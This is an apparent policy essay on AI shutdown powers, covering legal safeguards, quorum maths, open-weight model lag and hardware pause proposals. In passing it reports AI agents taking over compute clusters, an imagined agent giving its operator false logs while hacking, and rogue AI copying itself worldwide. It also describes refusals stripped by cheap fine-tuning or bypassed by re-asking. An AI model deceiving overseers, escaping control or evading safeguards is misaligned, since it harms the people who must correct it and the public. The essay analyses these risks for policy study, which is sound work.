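An attacker may also want to prevent a shutdown. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, the devices meant to shut it down in dangerous conditions. A fault in their software exposed the intrusion by shutting the plant down. If the software had worked, the hackers might have been able to cause an accident and keep the safety system from responding.

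An AI switch's vulnerability would depend on how an order reaches the machines. Under H.R. 9917, people at the company would receive the order and could call the department to check that it was genuine. An automatic command to chips would remove that check. Researchers who suggested renewable chip licences warned that criminals might try to exploit them, according to a 2024 summary on Slashdot.

### Legal limits and the time they take

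Most of the proposed remedies address more than one of these failures, and some of them delay a shutdown.

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Delay before a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Political misuse and orders on weak evidence | Long if the facts are disputed |
| Written reasons | Careless or political orders | Perhaps half an hour for a short statement |
| Time limits | Shutdowns that outlast the danger | None |
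| Court approval in advance | Unlawful orders | Hours to weeks |
| Court review afterwards | Unlawful orders that stay in force | None |
| Compensation | Careless orders | None directly, but officials may hesitate |
| Public reporting | Misuse, capture and failure to act | None |
| One body orders, another executes | Misuse and forged orders | The time needed to contact the other body |
| Quorum | One person's mistake or bad motive | The time until enough holders answer |

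Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to write brief reasons and another 40 to get a colleague's agreement, for a total of 70 minutes. If the law also requires a hearing the next morning, the total could easily be 20 hours. The Hugging Face agents took over several clusters in under 13 hours, which would have left time for the first two steps but not for the hearing.

An organisation that needs nobody's permission can act faster. On 28 July 2026, after the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers in one of its own tests, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

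Court review after a shutdown avoids most of the delay. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can, in an emergency, authorise the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could likewise make an order lapse unless a court confirmed it within a week. H.R. 9917 leaves it to the company to challenge the order, so an unchallenged order could stay in force indefinitely.

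A time limit on shutdown orders also needs strict rules on renewal, as India's internet shutdowns show. In January 2020, in a case about a five-month shutdown in Kashmir, India's Supreme Court ruled that indefinite internet suspensions were illegal. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days, but officials could issue a new order when the old one expired. In 2023 they used a series of short orders to keep mobile internet off in the state of Manipur for most of seven months. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are becoming more common worldwide each year.

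A stricter rule could require new evidence and a higher authority's approval each time a shutdown is renewed. The law would also have to define when service has returned. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* points out that this is hard to establish after long internet shutdowns. An AI company whose model came back with half its functions disabled might still be under a shutdown in practice.

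Publishing the orders has not solved the problem either. Indian law requires publication, yet the Indian Express reported 108 shutdowns in 2020, the year of the ruling, and 116 in 2023. The count fell to 65 in 2025, the lowest since 2017, so publication may have helped eventually. Opponents can challenge a published order in court, but publication doesn't guarantee that courts or voters will act.

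A list of orders also leaves out the cases in which officials did nothing. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes did not become public until a year after the agency made it. An AI law could require the responsible department to record each serious incident reported to it and its decision, and to publish the record after, say, 90 days. This would probably do more against capture than any other remedy in the table, because officials would have to justify their inaction too.

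Narrow conditions for a shutdown limit misuse, but they can exclude the emergency that lawmakers had in mind. H.R. 9917 excludes structured testing, so it may not cover the break-in that prompted the bill. A law could instead require less evidence for briefly pausing one test than for stopping a model that hospitals use.

The FAA's response to a later Boeing failure is a good template for a narrow order. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the agency grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and on 24 January it approved an inspection that each had to pass before flying again. It was clear which aircraft the order covered and what would end it. An AI order could likewise name a version of a model, its dangerous behavior and a test it had to pass. That test would be less conclusive than the aircraft inspection, because an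 engineer can see whether a panel's bolts are in place, but no inspection can establish that a model will never misbehave.

Written reasons, which the June order lacked, make later review possible. But officials can meet a requirement to give reasons with a standard paragraph about national security, so a law would have to say what the reasons must contain. A reasonable start would be to require answers to Feldgoise and colleagues' questions about the source of the incident and the least disruptive way to end it.

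Who pays for a mistaken shutdown affects how careful officials are. If the mistake costs the company $300 million and the department nothing, the department has too little reason to check its evidence. But if the department has to compensate the company from its own budget, it may leave a dangerous system running, because it would pay for a mistake but gain nothing from preventing a disaster. Paying compensation from general government funds and publishing the amount would be a better compromise. The law should also deny compensation to companies whose own negligence led to the order.

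Separating the body that orders a shutdown from the one that carries it out makes it harder for an official to act alone, but it does little unless the second body can lawfully refuse a plainly defective order. Many governments already have this separation when they shut down the internet, because private telephone companies run the networks. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered these companies to cut off their customers, and Vodafone said it was legally obliged to comply. A right to refuse would cause delay, and some companies would use it in bad faith.

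### How much a quorum helps

A quorum rule requires a set number of independent key holders to agree before an action takes effect. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. His colleagues knew it was a drill, so checking with one of them would probably have prevented the mistake. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction and afterwards required two people to approve an alert.

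Suppose three people hold keys to an AI shutdown. Each wrongly approves an unnecessary shutdown 5% of the time and wrongly fails to approve a necessary one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If two of the three must agree, an unnecessary shutdown goes ahead when exactly two of them approve it or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

A necessary shutdown fails when at least two holders fail to approve it:

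3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

| Rule | Chance of approving an unnecessary shutdown | Chance of blocking a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree results in fewer unnecessary shutdowns than relying on a single holder, and it blocks fewer necessary ones. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates unnecessary shutdowns, but it blocks more than a quarter of the necessary ones because any holder can veto them.

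The difference is larger when most alarms are false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alarms are real. A single holder would order about 48 unnecessary shutdowns and 45 necessary ones, so more than half would be mistakes. If two of three holders had to agree, they would order about seven unnecessary shutdowns and miss one or two real emergencies.

These gains depend on the holders making their mistakes independently. If all three follow the same report, they make the same mistakes, and the error rates return to 5% and 10% whichever rule applies. If they follow the same report in half of cases and judge independently in the rest, the two-of-three rule gives error rates of about 2.9% and 6.4%.

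An AI system might itself cause such shared mistakes. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations while giving its operator false logs. Three officials who relied on those logs would all conclude that nothing was wrong. The holders should therefore rely on different evidence. One could examine the developer's logs, another could examine the cloud provider's network records, and the third could read reports from victims.

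A quorum offers even less protection against bad faith if one government appoints all the holders. Suppose each holder would approve a politically motivated order 90% of the time. A two-of-three quorum would then approve it 97% of the time, slightly more often than one holder deciding alone. Having a court or the legislature appoint some of the holders would help, as long as they didn't all belong to the same party.

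Requiring more holders to agree also delays the decision. If the three answer after 10 minutes, 40 minutes and five hours, a two-of-three rule gives a decision after 40 minutes, while a unanimity rule takes five hours. A law could let any one holder order a six-hour pause and require two to extend it. Based on the figures in the table, this rule would start a pause in 99.9% of real emergencies, but also in about one in seven false alarms. That trade-off would be worthwhile for a test run but not for a model that a hospital relies on.

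### Governments without a defined power

Supporters of a shutdown power reply that if no law covers an emergency, the government will use a law made for another purpose, with weaker protections. The Commerce Department did this in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments may take the danger seriously only after an emergency has begun, when they would have little time to design a careful procedure.

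Perez lists who may order a halt under various AI instruments. Under some of them, including the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, no outside authority can order one. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident". Representative Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) on his office's website. Rozenshtein drew a similar conclusion from the June order and asked Congress for "meaningful standards and a defined process".

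Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse a shutdown power than to solve an emergency with it. Legislators proposed an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and abandoned it, according to Reason, partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Like today's supporters of a shutdown power, the bill's sponsors presented it as a narrower replacement for an existing power, since the Communications Act of 1934 already let a president close communications facilities in wartime. When the bill failed, that older and vaguer power stayed in place.

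But a new law restrains officials only if it stops them from using older laws instead. H.R. 9917's main provisions would not prevent the commerce secretary from sending another letter like the one in June, and he might prefer a letter if the new procedure required more evidence. The supporters' argument is therefore much stronger for a law that makes its procedure the only lawful way to order a shutdown.

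American courts have previously enforced a decision by Congress to withhold a power from the president. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in 1947.

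## Open models, dispersed computing and resilience

Even a lawful, well-judged shutdown order works only if it goes to someone who controls the machines running the system. OpenAI could stop its research model in July 2026 because it ran every known copy. Once copies are on other people's machines, a government has to find each owner and persuade or force them to stop running the model.

### What an order to one operator cannot reach

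Published weights are the clearest gap in the power to shut down AI systems. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. It can be downloaded in a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, and it fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips.

Smaller models run on ordinary private machines, where neither the developer nor a cloud company can see what they are doing. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

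The owner of a private copy can run only as many agents as the available chips allow. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 50 agents at once. An attack with 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages in the Hugging Face incident, would need 24 servers, or 192 chips. Renting them from a cloud company for three days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $28,000. A criminal group could afford that, but the cloud company might notice the attack and cut it off.

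Theft can have the same effect as publication. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and someone posted them on a public forum within about two weeks. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. A thief who kept the weights secret would be even harder to stop, because officials might not know that a copy existed.

Foreign data centres matter more for running models than for training the most advanced ones. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15%. Orders in those two countries could therefore reach most of the machines suitable for frontier training. But cloud companies offer AI chips in 30 countries, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. An American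 order can make an American company stop its service worldwide, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can't compel a Chinese company in the same way.

Training spread over many sites is a smaller problem so far. If one company runs all the sites, a single order can stop them together, but separate owners can each carry on after the others stop. If 50 equal sites shared a training run and an order closed ten, the other 40 could finish the job in about 25% more time.

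INTELLECT-1, the 2024 model that machines in several countries trained together, has 10 billion weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took nearly 100 times as many. Later dispersed runs have been larger, but published weights are the more urgent problem because people can run them without training anything.

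### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Most estimates put the best open models only months behind the best closed ones, so the copies that an order can't reach matter much more than they would if the gap were five years.

Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When the researchers required it to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

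Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

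On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a real company might have.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag |
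|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall capability of the best open models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | July | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking ability for models from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October doesn't prove that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests.

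The true gap may be larger than these figures show. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some outside companies run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores and makes the gap look larger.

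An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed at seven months, an open model would match them in November, but AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

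About half a year is a reasonable assumption for hacking. There is much less evidence about other dangers, because AISI tested only hacking and a general index may not reflect skills such as biological weapons design.

### What stopping a closed model would buy

Suppose officials discover two months after a closed model's release that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems, and they order the developer to withdraw it. If an equally capable open model appears six months after the closed one, the order gives hospitals four months to repair their systems, or two months if the lag is only four. The order would still be worthwhile if hospitals used that time, but it would not remove the danger.

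The time is much less useful if repairs are slow. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital may wait months for a supplier to approve a change to its equipment.

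An early shutdown might also slow open models if their developers depend on closed ones. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, withdrawing GPT-5.5 at its April launch would have deprived Z.ai of some training material. An order in late June would have been too late, because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights.

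Governments would therefore also have to regulate releases of open models to keep a dangerous ability from the public for longer than the lag. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This gap is odd, since closed models are the ones a government could still ask a developer to withdraw later.

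A law could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or to offer it only through their own service for the first few months. They could then see how people misused it before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Developers could also train the model without the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a small model. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material. Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

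The effectiveness of any such rule depends on the least cautious developer. If three companies have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 80% chance of withholding its model's weights, the chance that all three do is about 51%. The leading open models in tests by AISI and CAISI are Chinese, so an effective limit on releases would probably need China's agreement.

### The case for spreading AI out

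People who favour open models see it as partly an advantage that the models are hard to stop. If thousands of organisations run their own copies, no single fault, hostile government or mistaken order can stop every copy.

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, includes this idea in a wider programme he calls d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). "Differential" means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, more than technologies that help attackers. Buterin also worries that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, so he doesn't argue that every technology should spread as fast as possible.

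Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best example of an open model helping a defender. Its staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after commercial providers' filters had blocked their work. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a general lesson, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted by Reason. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

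A closed developer could meet part of this need by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5, but the June export order cut off the defenders' access for two weeks. A security team with a model's weights on its own machines would not have lost access to it. AISI notes that providers can't change or withdraw open models once they are in use.

Gomes argues that restricting open models could reduce safety by driving users to places nobody supervises. Most countries can't train frontier models, so without open weights they must rent access from foreign companies. If governments restrict both open weights and rented access, some users will turn to smuggled chips or providers in countries with looser rules. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which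 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

The smuggling case shows that some buyers will evade a restriction, but it doesn't show how many others gave up. The survey is weaker evidence, because an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot at work has little in common with a country that loses access to open weights. A restriction that stops 80% of dangerous users can still be worthwhile, even if it makes the rest harder to watch. Gomes's argument is more convincing for ordinary uses, such as translation for a health ministry, where a ban would cause real losses and prevent little harm.

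Spreading AI out also makes it harder for one company or government to dominate others, which is an important advantage if officials abuse a central shutdown power. But open weights distribute only the finished models. The companies that own the largest data centres can still train the next ones and run many more copies of the current ones.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Open weights and dispersed computing make a model harder to shut down, whether or not the order is justified. Officials can reverse a mistaken shutdown of a closed model the next day, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once a developer has published them.

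A developer can't rely on a model's built-in refusals either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. He points out that the method also worked on a closed model whose developer let customers train it further, so restricting open weights would not eliminate the problem. But the closed model's developer can inspect the training examples, ban the customer or stop offering the feature. AISI explains that an open model's developer permanently loses these options.

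The leading open models also started with weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

Openness is a net benefit only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works well for widely used software that updates itself, since one repair protects every user. Papadatos's objection is right for old hospital equipment and even stronger for biological weapons, because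 software updates can't protect people from a virus.

Because a release is permanent, developers have good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. Suppose three more months of testing would cost users $50 million a month in lost benefits, or $150 million in total, and would have a 1% chance of revealing a serious danger. Waiting is worthwhile on average if that danger would cause more than $15 billion of harm. A small translation model could hardly do that much damage, so its developer should publish it promptly, but a developer should wait if a model might help someone start a pandemic, which could do far more.

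### Backup suppliers

A hospital that relies on AI can protect itself against outages by using two suppliers. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). That reduces the expected interruption from about 88 hours a year to about 53 minutes.

The benefit mostly disappears if one order can stop both. Suppose such orders are in force for a fraction c of the time, and the suppliers' other failures are still independent. The hospital then has neither service for this fraction of the time:

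c + (1 − c) × 0.01²

If c is 0.1%, the result is about 0.11%, or nearly ten hours a year. Adding more suppliers would hardly help if the order covered them too. Keeping a smaller open model on the hospital's own machines, outside the order, would help more, even if that model were unavailable 5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Unavailable | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
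| Two suppliers, with a shared order in force 0.1% of the time | 0.11% | 9.6 hours |
| The same two suppliers and a local open model | 0.0055% | 29 minutes |

The June 2026 order to Anthropic lasted 18 days. A customer that bought Fable 5 from Anthropic and kept a cloud company's version as a backup would have lost both. Suppliers can also share less obvious points of failure, such as a data centre, network cable or security software.

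Attackers can use backups in the same way. A criminal who can switch between three models is stopped only when all three are unavailable, so an order to one developer may delay the criminal by an afternoon at most.

Some British companies argue that Britain as a country needs backups too. Mark Boost of Civo told ITPro that relying on foreign technology gives other governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over Britain's infrastructure, defence systems and economy. In a survey by Proton, 74% of respondents said they worried about losing access to services. Proton is a Swiss company that competes with American email and storage services, so it benefits from this concern, as Civo does.

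The concern is still reasonable, because British customers lost Fable 5 over a letter from an American official, and they had no vote on the law behind it or convenient way to challenge it. A British supplier would only partly solve the problem, since it would probably still need American chips and the British government could order it to shut down. Using both domestic and foreign suppliers would protect a hospital better than relying on either alone. Open weights stored in Britain would make the country more independent still, but British ministers would also find them harder to shut down.

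### Controlling only the largest computers

A government could supervise only the largest data centres and training runs. Most researchers, hospitals and small companies would then never need a permit, and inspectors could concentrate on a manageable number of sites.

A model may be dangerous without taking much compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a closed model released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it calls the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24, less than a tenth as many. The two scored 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a difference well within the margin of error. Of the two, only GPT-5 is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

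Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover both models, along with many less capable ones. It wouldn't cover someone who downloads a finished model and removes its safeguards, because that takes very little compute. Controlling the largest machines therefore works best for slowing the first appearance of a new capability. Open developers might then slow down too, especially if they learn from the frontier models, but the models they had already published would stay in use.

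Gomes proposes three rules that would combine open weights with hardware controls. Large training runs would produce a signed record, the most capable models would run only on machines that could prove their identity, and these machines would check in regularly with an authority. A missed check-in would restrict the machine's capabilities without shutting it down immediately, so a hospital with a broken connection could keep working. A group of states could set the rules, and regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking.

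Sharing the authority in this way makes it harder for one country to cut off another. The rule tying models to particular machines is the weakest part, because ordinary published weights also run on chips that don't enforce it. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them, but then the model would no longer be open in the usual sense. Gomes compares the years when older chips would remain outside the system to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when new rules took effect gradually as people replaced their cars. The comparison is fair for harms that grow with the number of machines, but too hopeful for a weapon that could be built with a few old ones.

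Buterin suggests limiting hardware only if legal liability for harm proves insufficient. He calls the limit a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware, according to Bitcoinist. The most powerful AI computers would contain chips that need weekly signatures from several international bodies. By withholding signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two, giving people time to prepare for a dangerous development.

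If the world's compute doubles every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about 3.3 years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about 6.6 years earlier. AI itself wouldn't return to its earlier state, because the models and training methods developed since then would remain. Laptops and small servers could keep running open models, so people would still have useful tools during the pause, including people who use them for crime.

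The number of signatures required would greatly affect the risk of an accidental pause. If three bodies must all sign each week, and each accidentally fails to do so in one week out of 1,000, the chance of at least one accidental pause in a year is about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, an accidental pause would be extremely unlikely, but no single body could start a pause when the other two wrongly kept signing.

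Buterin's proposal is best suited to a danger that builds over months and depends on very large computers, such as a company training a much more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it. Even then, hospitals and businesses that use models in large data centres would lose most of their AI services, so the bodies would need strong evidence before acting.

### An AI that has already spread

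The hardest case is an AI system that has copied itself to machines around the world and threatens people on a large scale. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. They would be sensible only in an extreme emergency, because each could do enormous damage.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work against computers inside solid buildings. The pulses could also destroy the power and communications systems that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

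Shutting down the whole internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, and people in many countries control its parts, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed. Even a partial shutdown would interrupt essential services.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. This could be more precise than the other two options, but it is speculative, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

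Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so preventing a crisis is paramount and governments should plan and coordinate before one occurs. His paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to individual data centres or isolating parts of a network, which he says are probably critical to an overall strategy. The paper is therefore good evidence against relying on a last-minute global switch, but not evidence that a country could do nothing.

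RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. If officials mistook an attack by an escaped American model for a Chinese one, they might retaliate against the government whose help they needed to shut down copies of the model in China.
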